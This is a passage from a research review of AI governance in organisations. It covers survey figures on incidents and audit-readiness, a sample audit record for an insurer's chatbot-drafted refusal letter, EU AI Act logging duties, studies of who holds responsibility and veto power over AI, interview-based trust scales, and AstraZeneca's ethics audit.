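In the bottom two rows, the 36% should be lower than the 8% if the organisations were alike, because an incident with material negative effects is a kind of AI incident. But the 202 companies are very large and nearly all of them use agents, which gives them more chances to fail. Some respondents may also have taken "incident" to mean something serious enough to report to a regulator.

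These figures are too far apart to compare the incident rate of a level 2 company in one survey with that of a level 4 company in another. Even within one survey, a company with better records may report more incidents because it notices more of them.

### The audit record for one letter

The insurer's home claims team keeps no record of its drafts. The second column below shows what a record for the burst pipe letter might look like if it did. The third column shows the records that usually remain when a handler uses a personal chatbot account, and the fourth shows those that usually remain with a drafting tool built into office software. Suppliers differ in what they keep, and business licences often let an administrator keep more.

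| Field | Entry for the letter | Personal chatbot account | Built-in drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Handler 4471, home claims | A private email address | Work login |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:06 | In the handler's own history | Usually kept |
| Model version | Release of 2 February, with the company's instructions, version 6 | Often only a product name | Usually missing |
| Prompt | "Accept the floor, refuse the furniture", with the file notes | In the history until the handler deletes it | Depends on the licence and settings |
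| Sources retrieved | None | Patchy | Depends on the licence and settings |
| Output | Draft citing an exclusion for gradual damage | In the history until the handler deletes it | Often lost once the handler accepts the text |
| Edits | Greeting and payment date changed; exclusion unchanged | Missing | Usually missing |
| Reviewer | None | Missing | Missing |
| Decision | Floor accepted, furniture refused; letter sent at 14:19 | Missing | Missing |

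Three weeks later, when the customer complains, a complaints officer can read down the second column. The exclusion appears in the output, so it came from the chatbot. The edits show that the handler left it in. The chatbot retrieved no sources, so it wrote the clause without consulting the customer's contract. No reviewer saw the letter, and the handler sent it 13 minutes after writing the prompt.

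The insurer can also use the record to decide what to fix. Telling the handler to be more careful would help a little, but connecting the chatbot to the customer's contract would help more, as would blocking any letter without a reviewer. If the sources field had listed last year's contract, the exclusion might have been real but out of date, and the insurer would need to fix its document store.

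The insurer can then look for other victims by searching the records for refusal letters with no retrieved sources and checking those first.

The officer could not do this in the cases shown in the last two columns. With a personal account, the most useful evidence is on the handler's own phone, and the handler has a reason to delete that evidence. With a built-in tool, the insurer may know who asked for a draft and when, but it has only the finished letter, which doesn't show which sentences came from the chatbot and which from the handler.

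If the insurer saves the draft, software can recover the edits by comparing it with the letter that went out. It is harder to show that the reviewer checked the letter. A name in the reviewer field proves only that someone clicked a button, and a reviewer who approves sixty letters an hour has not compared each one with its contract. A record of which clauses the reviewer opened would be better evidence, but collecting it would mean monitoring staff more closely.

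The record creates its own risk because it holds a second copy of the customer's file notes. The insurer has to limit who can read the records and decide when to delete them. If it deletes them too soon, it cannot answer late complaints.

An AI agent needs a longer record. If it opens the file, drafts and sends the letter, and approves a payment, the insurer needs a line for each action, showing the permission that allowed it and anyone who approved it. Few organisations are close to this. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% of organisations in the EY and Oxford Economics survey let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, so at least 35% gave agents this authority without being able to do all three.

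### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The provider (usually the company that developed the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the supplier holds the logs, the deployer depends on the supplier for access.

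These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Annex III includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A chatbot that drafts letters about burst pipes is not on the list, so the insurer could comply with Article 12 without logging it. If the insurer sold health insurance and used AI to set premiums, it would need logs for that system.

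Even then, the log could contain less than the record above. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act states the purposes of the log and lets the provider choose its fields. A provider could record only the prompt and the output, leaving the insurer to record the edits, the reviewer and the decision in its own systems.

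### Saying "audit-ready"

O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, reports that only 27% "actually are". O'Bannon attributes this to many organisations having built the foundations of AI governance but struggling to put their policies into practice, which fits EY's results.

The strength of the 27% figure as evidence depends on how it was measured. If assessors had visited the companies and asked for records, the 47-point gap would be strong evidence that companies overrate themselves. More often, a survey asks the same respondents about particular practices, such as whether they keep logs, and counts those who say yes to all of them. In that case, the 27% is a second self-assessment with more detailed questions. The gap would still be informative, because people give more modest answers to specific questions than to general ones, but its size would depend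 on how many practices the survey listed.

This matters because a company can be ready for one audit and not another. If the list had five practices and 77% of companies had each one, independently of the others, only 27% (0.77⁵) would have all five. Companies that have one practice usually have others as well, so the real numbers would differ, but the share of companies with every practice can be low even when the share with each one is fairly high.

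For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 950 senior leaders how confident they were that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. According to Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, 78% lacked full confidence.

In one survey, 74% of enterprises call themselves audit-ready, while in Grant Thornton's, 22% of leaders are fully confident of passing an audit. Grant Thornton's question uses the words "independent" and "90 days", which make people picture a real auditor and a deadline. The 22% also counts only full confidence, so the other 78% would include leaders who were fairly sure of passing. Grant Thornton sells audits and advice, so it benefits when leaders feel unprepared.

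## Studies of who is responsible for AI in organisations

An auditor who reads the record of the burst pipe letter will ask the insurer who is responsible for the letter. "Responsible" can mean three different things, and the insurer may have a different person for each.

Responsibility for AI can mean being named as the person in charge, having to answer for the system's use, or having the power to stop it. Suppose an insurer names a responsible AI lead in its formal AI policy, but the head of claims must explain the insurer's letter to the customer, and only the IT department can stop the system. If a survey asked whether the insurer had defined responsibility for AI, it could truthfully answer yes just because it had named a lead.

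In 2007 the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined the duty to answer more exactly. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) summarises his idea of accountability as a relationship in which people are responsible for their decisions and may face consequences. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for large language models, describes the same relationship as one in which an "actor" has to explain to a "forum". If the insurer's AI lead writes a quarterly report that nobody reads, there is an actor but no forum. The head of claims has a forum, because the board can ask about the letter and cut their bonus if the explanation is poor.

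Bovens's relationship does not include power over the system, so a study of responsibility has to ask about that power separately. Few do.

### Which posts exist and what they can do

Frimpong and Botchey did ask about it. They surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations in six regions, of which 73% used AI and another 14% planned to within 18 months. The questionnaire listed six posts or bodies and asked whether the organisation had each one. Frimpong and Botchey give the results by region, and adding up the regions produces these totals:

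| Post or body | Organisations | Share of 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI lead | 99 | 28% |
| AI governance committee | 93 | 26% |
| AI risk or compliance officer | 45 | 13% |
| Chief AI officer | 39 | 11% |
| AI ethics officer | 23 | 7% |
| Algorithmic auditor | 8 | 2% |

Another 137 organisations (39%) had none of the six. Committees were less common in Frimpong and Botchey's sample than ethics boards were in the Stanford and Accenture survey. That survey covered only large companies, while nearly half of Frimpong and Botchey's organisations had fewer than 250 employees.

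In North America, 41% of organisations had a responsible AI lead, while organisations in Asia-Pacific preferred committees (39%). Latin America had the highest share of risk or compliance officers, at 28%, but that is only 10 of 36 organisations.

Most of the people in charge of AI governance are in middle or upper management. Of the 284 respondents who described the seniority of their top AI governance role, 95 put it at vice-president or director level and 106 at manager or senior manager level. Another 43 had a committee without a formal leader, and only 22 placed the role among top executives (the C-suite). Yet 39 organisations reported a chief AI officer, so at least 17 of them did not describe their top governance role as a C-suite one. In those organisations, either the chief AI officer is less senior than the title suggests or someone else is in charge of AI governance.

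When asked whom the AI lead reports to, 79 of 282 respondents answered "not sure", the most common answer. The lead most often reports to the chief risk officer (48 organisations), and slightly more often to a human resources executive (30) than to the board (29) or the chief executive (27). The uncertainty is a poor sign, because Frimpong and Botchey had required respondents to know their organisation's reporting systems. If a senior manager doesn't know whom the AI lead reports to, it is unclear who would hold the lead to account.

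On authority, 285 respondents answered:

- 58 said the role could approve or veto AI systems.
- 113 called it advisory but influential.
- 56 said it was limited to documentation or compliance.
- 39 called it symbolic.
- 19 were not sure.

The 58 are about 20% of those who answered, or 16.5% of the whole sample. Even these figures may overstate how many can stop a system, because someone who can veto a purchase may be unable to switch off a chatbot that four hundred handlers already use. Hale (2026), in *Chief AI Officers are now a common sight in businesses*, describes a later study with a similar result for chief AI officers, who often have little independent responsibility.

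### Four profiles and an odd self-rating

Frimpong and Botchey then sorted the organisations into four groups with cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases. They compared organisations on the number of posts; the top role's seniority, authority, resources and breadth of duties; the use of AI; and the organisation's own rating of its governance maturity from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

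| Profile | Organisations | Average number of posts | With none of the six posts | Authority (average) | Self-rated maturity (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutionalised | 79 | 1.76 | 1.3% | 3.51 | 3.81 |
| Absence | 72 | 0 | 100% | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| Operational | 113 | 1.23 | 5.3% | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| Symbolic | 87 | 0.33 | 66.7% | 1.46 | 1.92 |

Institutionalised organisations have posts with authority, staff and senior support. Operational ones have functioning posts within departments but little senior support. In symbolic ones, authority and resources are limited.

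The organisations in the absence group, which had no governance posts, rated their maturity at 2.94, higher than the 2.57 in the operational group, where people were doing governance work. Frimpong and Botchey do not comment on this difference.

One explanation is that an AI lead finds faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. A new lead at the insurer would discover in the first month that the home claims team keeps no drafts, and might rate the company 2. An insurer without a lead might rate itself 3 because nobody had looked for such faults.

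The maturity score of 2.94 may instead reflect the design of the form. Most of its questions about governance offered "not sure" as an answer, but the maturity question didn't, so managers with no opinion had to choose a number. They may have chosen the middle of the scale, which is very close to 2.94.

The grouping matters even more, because two-thirds of the symbolic group, 58 organisations, also had none of the six posts, and that group rated itself lowest of all. If the organisations without posts in each group rated themselves at their group's average, the 137 organisations without a post would average about 2.5, and the 214 with at least one would average about 2.9. On that estimate, organisations with a post rate themselves higher on average, and the reversal is true only of the two groups that are adjacent in the table.

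The remaining evidence still casts doubt on self-assessment, because organisations with nobody in post rated themselves at about 2.5, almost level with the operational group. A customer could therefore learn almost nothing from an insurer's own rating of "2 or 3 out of 5" about whether anyone there was in charge of the chatbot.

The self-rating also helped determine the groups, so organisations that rated themselves highly were more likely to be in the institutionalised group. That group's 3.81 therefore partly reflects the sorting and cannot show that authority and resources raise maturity. The sorting could also have moved organisations with low ratings and no posts into the symbolic group, which would have raised the absence group's average.

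The boundary between the "absence" and "symbolic" groups looks unreliable for another reason. Frimpong and Botchey say that their figures on authority cover only organisations with at least one post, but 285 organisations answered and only 214 had one of the six posts. Some of the other 71 may have had a post under a different title. Sixty-six organisations gave no usable answer about authority, and the absence group has 72 members with an average authority of almost exactly zero. That group probably consists mostly of organisations that left the question blank, so the boundary may depend partly on how people filled in the form.

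### Is the governance symbolic?

The label "symbolic" comes from a 1977 theory by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders, without changing how they work. An insurer that appointed an AI lead to satisfy its regulator but never consulted the lead would fit the theory.

Frimpong and Botchey's symbolic group is a weaker fit for the idea that organisations create posts for show, because 58 of the 87 had no post to show outsiders. The survey also did not cover why organisations created their posts, so a weak role might be for show or might just be new. Better evidence comes from the 39 respondents, 14% of those who answered, who described their own organisation's top role as symbolic. Few people would give such an unflattering answer without reason.

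The sample probably makes governance posts look more common than they are. Frimpong and Botchey spent seven months finding organisations through company websites, press releases, professional networks and job advertisements, using searches such as "AI ethics officer". This made organisations that had such posts, or were hiring for them, easier to find. The researchers also asked recipients to forward the survey. They counted each response as one organisation without asking for its name, so two managers at the same bank could count as two banks. They rightly describe the figures as indicative.

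The study was also meant to compare industries, but it reports only how many organisations each industry contributed. Banks, insurers and other financial firms were the largest group, with 68, but the paper doesn't report how many of them gave anyone a veto.

### Accountability at the top

KPMG found responsibility for AI much higher up. Kelly (2026), in *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*, reports that 64% of UK firms in KPMG's survey placed accountability for AI decisions in the C-suite or above, compared with 54% elsewhere. In 39% of the UK firms it lay with a named executive, and in 25% with the chief executive or executive committee. According to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), the latest round of the survey covered 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, territories and jurisdictions in July and August. If each contributed equally, about 107 of the leaders were from the UK,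 and the margin of error on the 64% would be about 9 points, nearly as large as the 10-point gap with the rest of the world.

American leaders gave similar answers in the spring. In KPMG's *AI Pulse Survey Q2* (2026), 32% placed accountability for decisions that AI informs or carries out with the chief executive or executive committee, 34% with a named top executive, 14% with business unit leaders and 10% with a central governance committee. But 67% also agreed that their chief executive actively owns AI, "with clear accountability for AI-related outcomes". If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% agreed with that statement but did not place accountability for decisions with the chief executive or executive committee.

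IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) shows the same contradiction on a larger scale, in an October survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, including the UK. Of these, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet when IBM asked which role was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17%. If each executive chose one answer, the group must have given at least six different answers.

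| Survey | Subject of the question | Answer | Closest meaning of "responsible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, October | Responsibility for AI risk | At board level: 98% | A name on a chart |
| KPMG, UK | Accountability for AI decisions | C-suite or above: 64% | A duty to answer |
| IBM, October | Responsibility for bad outcomes from agents | Chief information or technology officer: 17% | A duty to answer |
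| Frimpong and Botchey | Seniority of the top AI governance role | C-suite: 8% | A name on a chart |
| Frimpong and Botchey | Authority of that role | Can approve or veto: 20% | The power to stop |

Most of these figures can be true at once. At the insurer, the board might list AI among its risks, a chief operating officer might answer for AI decisions, and the AI lead might be a middle manager who gives advice. KPMG and IBM, which both sell help with AI governance, surveyed senior executives. These executives are likely to know about responsibilities at their own level and may be inclined to claim them. Frimpong and Botchey included many smaller organisations and asked about a specialised post, which a firm with sixty employees would be unlikely to create.

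The 17% may reflect differences between companies rather than confusion within them. IBM takes it as a sign that there is no clear consensus on accountability, and *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) finds the same spread across several studies, with the technology chief, the vendor and the board all among the answers. But each company could still be clear about who is responsible, since one insurer may have chosen its risk officer and another its technology officer. To find confusion inside a company, a researcher would have to ask two of its executives separately and compare their answers.

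There is some evidence that firms divide responsibility for AI among several people or bodies. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) summarises the British financial regulators' 2024 survey, in which 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, although most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. BSI, which sells AI certification, likewise says that most organisations spread responsibility for AI strategy, risk and oversight across several functions. Sharing the work can be sensible if each person has a defined part, but it can also fail customers if each person assumes that another is checking.

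IBM's October survey also contains the closest thing to a measure of Bovens's forum. Eight in ten executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, so somebody had probably been asked to explain it. Only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response. Not every incident calls for a new policy, but the figure suggests that many organisations did nothing further after hearing the explanation.

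Responsibility without full control is also common. In June, IBM (2026) reported that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in a global survey of 2,000 technology executives were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM's *AI investment in UKI is set to surge* (2026) gives 62% for the 130 respondents from the UK and Ireland. The word "fully" raises the figure, since nobody fully controls software from an outside supplier. A technology chief who can't retrain a chatbot may still be able to switch it off within a minute, which is the most important form of control.

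### From supplier to user and back

Outside suppliers are a growing part of this problem. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the British regulators' latest survey, which covered 196 financial firms, including insurers. Third parties provided 39% of the firms' AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35%. The regulators warn that differences in who responded limit comparisons with 2024.

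Chaturvedi and colleagues divide those involved with a language model into four groups, which helps to show where the burst pipe letter went wrong.

| Group | What it controls | At the insurer | What would have stopped the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | The underlying model and its releases | The model's developer | A model that invents fewer clauses |
| Integrators | Instructions, document search, tools and interface | The company that built the chatbot | A link to the customer's contract |
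| Deployers | Policy, roles and the place of the tool in the work | The insurer | A rule that no letter leaves without a check |
| Overseers | Checks on the others | Internal auditors, a regulator | A sample of letters compared with contracts |

Each group could have prevented the error, so each can blame another. The developer can say that it warns users to check the output. The chatbot's builder can say that the insurer never paid for the document link, and the insurer can say that it bought a product sold for writing business letters.

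For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had built AI into their core work. Ten said they had to have "blind faith" that third parties complied with the rules. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that did not talk to each other. Three regarded the AI's provider or developer as accountable for the system.

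All three of those people were also among the ten who spoke of blind faith. They held the supplier accountable but had little means of checking what it did, so in Bovens's terms the supplier had nobody to explain itself to. They were also all mid-level staff at companies with 40,000 to 100,000 employees. This may be chance with so few people, but in a company that size, an employee who uses a tool may never have met the person who signed the contract for it.

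McCormack and colleagues recruited their fifteen interviewees through their own professional networks, and seven of them worked for software-as-a-service companies, which are often suppliers themselves. The counts cover what came up in the interviews and can't be used to estimate percentages across industry.

Two interviewees also mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. If that is common, a supplier's certificate is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. The insurer might accept a certificate for the supplier's data security and record the chatbot as checked, though the certificate did not cover letters to customers. In IBM's October survey, only 21% of executives said their organisation continuously monitored the risks of third-party AI, and 13% said it required independent assurance or certification.

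Executives also disagree about who should bear the blame. Asked about legal liability when an AI system causes significant harm, 20% in IBM's survey wanted the deployer and vendor to share it in proportion, and 14% wanted the vendor to bear it. Another 19% said that settling liability needed a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist. A survey of 200 senior managers in the UK, commissioned by the software company ABBYY, found more support for sharing, at 35%. However, its question covered any harmful or incorrect output, and managers may accept a share of the blame for a wrong letter more readily than legal liability for serious harm. The 88% of executives in the Stanford and Accenture survey who looked to the developers of foundation models were asked about mitigating risks, not about blame.

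### Which mechanisms researchers have tested

People disagree about who should be responsible for AI, but there is little research on which arrangements work. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work from January 2022 to March 2026 and selected 122 studies from 4,512 records. They sorted accountability mechanisms into technical controls, human oversight, organisational governance, and documentation and traceability. They concluded that researchers have argued for most of these mechanisms without measuring them.

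Most existing measurement is technical. Researchers count how often models invent facts or produce biased answers, and they test software that detects such errors. One method is to compare each claim in an answer with a trusted document. If the burst pipe letter made four claims and the contract supported three, the letter would score 0.75, and a system with a threshold of 0.85 would send it to a reviewer. Another method, which needs no document, is to ask the model the same question ten times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This would miss an exclusion that the chatbot invented in the same way every time.

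A higher threshold catches more errors but also sends more good letters to busy reviewers. At 0.70, the letter would have gone out without review. Chaturvedi and colleagues regard choosing the threshold as a decision about accountability, for which the organisation should record its reasons. At the insurer, that would mean naming the person who chose 0.85.

Governance research does not measure oversight or redress (putting things right for the person harmed). Studies often call for a human in the loop without specifying who that person should be, what evidence they should use, or what authority they should have to overrule the system.

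Enforcement hasn't supplied the missing evidence either, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

An organisation can run its own test of the power to stop a system. The insurer could ask its AI lead, on an ordinary working day, to have the chatbot switched off for the home claims team, and record how long it took, how many people had to agree and whether anyone refused. In IBM's October survey, 29% of executives expected that by 2027 they would need to be able to halt AI agents immediately across their whole organisation.

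## Interviews and case reports from inside organisations

Surveys can show how many organisations have an AI policy or an AI lead, but they show little about how those arrangements work day to day or why they fail. Interviews and case reports give more of that detail, though for far fewer organisations.

### Eight scales in place of one

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, the software engineering researchers Jan Bosch, Rick Kazman, Henry Muccini and Helena Holmström Olsson interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Most were software architects or technical leaders, in fields such as telecoms, defence, car safety, banking, government and business software. The interviewees described how their organisations decide how far to trust generative AI, both when it helps write software and when it is part of the finished product.

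The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else. Generative AI makes that hard. An interviewee from an aviation software company called this the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, meaning that most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong.

The organisations differed so much in how they dealt with this that the researchers gave up on a single scale. They built a "health check" with eight scales of five levels each. The first five rows of the table describe the system, and the last three describe the organisation around it.

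| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of the AI | Helps with small tasks under direct control | Works inside a set workflow | Acts within one subsystem | Takes part in work on the whole system, within coded limits | Acts across systems and organisations |
| Assurance | Individual judgement | Human review at set points | Written review procedures and test gates | Automatic checks and live monitoring | Checks that change with operating data |
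| Data | Staff use whatever is available | Known owners, no enforcement | Access controls and recorded origins | Enforced limits on sensitive data | A design that prevents exposure |
| Containment | No isolation | Defined interfaces only | AI confined to some subsystems, with outputs checked | Ordinary software does the core work | AI never trusted, independent checkers |
| Traceability | Nobody can reconstruct decisions | Explanations on request, not kept | Automatic, searchable logs | Logs linked to requirements and policies | Full trace, and people still understand the whole system |
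| Governance | No policies | Guidelines without enforcement | Written policies, approved tools, defined roles | Tools and processes enforce the policies | Policies change with evidence and fit regulation |
| Human oversight | No systematic review | People step in after a problem | People review outputs before action | People monitor and step in exceptionally | People set aims and limits |
| Workforce skills | Too few juniors becoming experts | Known problem, no response | Tracking and some training | Planned training and new roles | Constant renewal of expertise |

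Unlike the maturity models from Kabir, IBM, the Open Data Institute and AWS, the health check includes the audit trail, at level 3 of its traceability scale. It does not cover fairness or bias, because the interviewees did not raise them as main concerns. An assessor could therefore apply all eight scales at the insurer without asking about the accurate but intimidating letter.

Governance varied more than anything else. Most of the companies selling software services to businesses were at level 2 or 3, and a retail bank was at level 4 because it requires a person in the loop for every AI system. A car safety architect's organisation was aiming for level 5 by helping to write an industry standard. Nobody described an organisation at level 4 or 5 on workforce skills.

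The bank, the study's clearest example of enforced governance, had a problem with shadow AI too. Its interviewee called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" because staff copied AI text into their work without recording where it came from.

### Four ways of establishing trust

Bosch and colleagues found four approaches to establishing trust, and some organisations used several at once.

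With operational trust, an organisation watches the results and corrects what goes wrong. The aviation company's software schedules airline crews, and about 10,000 crew members look at each schedule and wonder why they didn't get a particular trip, so they notice faults quickly. This approach works badly when nobody sees the errors or when a single error is a disaster.

In engineering, trust comes from tests, reviews and risk analysis before release. A consultant who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies would break a customer's wish for one-button operation into some 250 parts and test each one. Once, engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop.

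Organisations that rely on statistical trust accept that outputs vary and decide how much variation is tolerable. A defence architect accepted changes in the AI's wording as long as the facts were correct, and wanted to monitor the system for gradual drift. Setting the limit is difficult, and the architect's customers struggled to define an acceptable range.

Containment starts from the assumption that the model can't be trusted at all. At a national government's digital service, software masks personal data before any input reaches the model. A telecoms architect applied the same idea to checking, and wanted one AI to write an output and a separate one to check it. Separate checking is expensive because the organisation may have to build and run two systems.

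The insurer could combine the last two approaches in its letters. Ordinary software would copy the relevant clause from the customer's contract, and the chatbot would write only the sentences around it. The wording could still vary, but the chatbot could not invent an exclusion as long as the software blocked any other clause.

### Level 3 in a car and in an airline's planning office

Two of the organisations had similar ratings on the system scales.

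| Scale | Car safety | Crew planning |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the AI | 2 | 2–3 |
| Assurance | 3, aiming for 5 | 3 |
| Data | 4 | 3 |
| Containment | 3 | 2 |
| Traceability | 3 | 3 |

Both have written review procedures and test gates, which put them at level 3 for assurance. That is enough for crew planning, because people complain about a bad plan and the airline can change it. The interviewee found AI most valuable for replanning a disrupted day, when feedback arrives in seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, when feedback takes weeks.

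The same level is dangerous in the car. The architect works on driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). If a million cars each used the system for an hour a day, there would still be three or four failures a year. Engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate the target with 95% confidence by testing alone. Reviews and test gates cannot provide that evidence, and the architect said of the whole field that "we don't have trustworthiness at all", except for very limited uses.

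The insurer looks more like the airline, since a wrong letter is rarely a catastrophe and the company can correct it, but the airline gets much better feedback. A customer who reads that the contract excludes furniture may believe it. If ten letters in a thousand contained an invented exclusion and one customer in five complained, the insurer would hear about two of the ten. It would have to check a sample of letters itself before it could rely on operational trust.

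### Safeguards that fit the AI's authority

Bosch and colleagues propose an "alignment hypothesis". They suggest that how far an organisation can trust its AI depends on whether four of the scales (assurance, data, containment and human oversight) are strong enough for the authority it has given the AI. If these safeguards are too weak, the organisation runs a risk it cannot manage, and if they are stronger than needed, it wastes resources. The right balance also depends on which approach to trust the organisation uses.

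The underwater vehicle fits the risky case well, because its engineers increased its authority and skipped the tests. The retail bank partly fits the costly case, because it requires human approval and confines its AI to approved documents even though the AI can only make suggestions. The interviewee admitted that these limits slowed the bank down but defended them as a deliberate trade-off.

The insurer could go from a good balance to a bad one in an afternoon by letting its chatbot send letters and approve payments without a handler, which would give the AI more authority without improving any safeguard.

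The researchers treat governance and traceability as context that affects what a mismatch means, rather than including them in the four supporting scales. Most maturity models put policies and audit trails at the centre. The insurer's experience suggests that traceability should have a larger role than the researchers give it, because without logs the insurer cannot tell whether its checks work.

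The hypothesis also needs clearer rules before anyone can test it, because the same organisation can count as both risky and reasonably protected. The researchers use the government's digital service as an example of excessive authority, because about 94% of its development staff use generative AI daily while its policies are unfinished. But the service also has some of the strongest containment in the study, which the researchers say elsewhere in the paper makes such heavy use tolerable.

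The scale for human oversight is also a problem because people check less at levels 4 and 5 than at level 3. An insurer whose handlers stopped reviewing every letter and stepped in only in exceptional cases could move from level 3 to level 4. Under the hypothesis, it would then count as better able to support powerful AI, but that is true only if its monitoring catches what the handlers used to catch.

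### The objection to a single ladder, and the reply

Bosch and Olsson had published a five-level maturity model in 2025. After the interviews, they and their co-authors concluded that describing progress as a single line hides more than it shows.

A single organisation can be at several maturity levels at once. One company that modernises old software for other businesses lets AI agents analyse whole systems by themselves but leaves design decisions to people. Critics of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) observed in the 1990s that different parts of an organisation usually work at different levels and seldom improve in the order the model predicts.

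Another reason is that the highest level does not suit every organisation. The researchers suggest that a safety-critical organisation may need level 5 for assurance and level 2 for the AI's authority, while an exploratory start-up may reasonably choose level 1 for assurance and level 4 for authority. Staged scoring, in which the lowest rating sets the overall level, would make this worse, because it would put the safety-critical organisation at level 2 for being careful about what its AI may do.

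Bosch and colleagues accept that ladders have lasted largely because executives grasp them more easily than a set of separate ratings. A ladder also makes the next step clear. If a board learns that the insurer is at level 2 and that level 3 requires one company-wide checking rule, it can assign the job and pay for it. The health check would give the same board eight numbers, each with five possible values, and no target. The researchers leave out the target on purpose because it depends on the organisation's field and aims, but somebody at the insurer still has to choose one.

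The health check is also more like a maturity ladder than it seems. Bosch and colleagues insist that higher levels are not inherently better. That is plainly true of the AI's authority, but hard to believe of traceability, where level 1 means that nobody can reconstruct a decision, or of workforce skills, where level 1 means that the organisation is running out of experts.

A sensible compromise would keep a scale of maturity levels for each safeguard and set the target level according to how the AI is used. The insurer might need level 3 for assurance and traceability when its chatbot drafts letters and a handler sends them, and level 4 before an agent may send them by itself. The Open Data Institute already accepts that level 2 or 3 may be enough in some situations, so not every maturity model would need a large change.

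### How far eighteen interviews go

Interviews are a good way to find out which practices exist. If one organisation in ten worked in a certain way, a random sample of 18 would include at least one such organisation about 85% of the time. The researchers found no important new dimension after the first ten interviews, which suggests that their list of dimensions is fairly complete for organisations like these.

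The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common anything is. Eight of the interviewees came from business software companies, so "most" of that group being at governance level 2 or 3 could mean five people. The absence of any organisation at the top level for workforce skills doesn't prove much either, because even a random sample of 18 could contain none if the true share were as high as about 15%.

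The sample wasn't random either, since the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. The organisations were mostly large and in Europe or North America. The researchers note that they heard little from compliance, legal or operations staff, or from the departments that use the AI's output. At the insurer, that would mean interviewing the IT architect but not the claims handlers. They also extrapolated many of the upper levels from what interviewees hoped to achieve, much as the CMM's designers did in 1993.

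Most importantly, the study did not measure outcomes such as errors. It therefore did not test the idea that well-matched safeguards produce more trustworthy use, which the researchers present only as a hypothesis. AI output is also unusually easy to check in software because code, unlike a letter, can be run to see whether it works.

### A year inside AstraZeneca

Interviews with one person per organisation can't show how governance develops over time. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, also spoke to 18 people, but all were involved in an audit at one company, the drug maker AstraZeneca. Over 12 months, Mökander and Floridi attended weekly meetings, read working documents and watched the auditors question staff. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) describes the same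 events, and three of its authors were AstraZeneca employees.

AstraZeneca had over 76,000 employees in business areas that ran themselves. In November 2020 its board published principles for ethical data and AI. The company then wrote an online playbook for developing and using AI, and a compliance document that turned each principle into more concrete statements. It also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses. In late 2021 it paid an outside firm to audit these measures.

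AstraZeneca took over six months to agree on its AI principles and another year to spread them through the business. A survey at any point in that year would have counted the company as having an AI policy. Even during the audit, some parts of the organisation had not heard of the compliance document.

Staff also disagreed about what the rules covered. One manager protested that "we are not doing any AI projects", only standard statistics on a large scale. AstraZeneca stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. Its rules cover an automated test that sorts patients into the groups of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. The insurer could do the same, listing the drafting chatbot as covered and the spell-checker as exempt.

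A list of examples did not give AstraZeneca an inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to identify projects for closer inspection. Managers may well put forward the projects they are proudest of.

In Kabir's maturity model, an organisation starts a register of AI models at stage 2 and sets up core policies and formal approval at stage 3. AstraZeneca did not follow that order, since it had the policies and the review board but no register. It also let each business area make its own arrangements under the shared principles, whereas an organisation at level 3 of the CMM has one standard process. Researchers observed that employees who worked directly with patients treated risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts.

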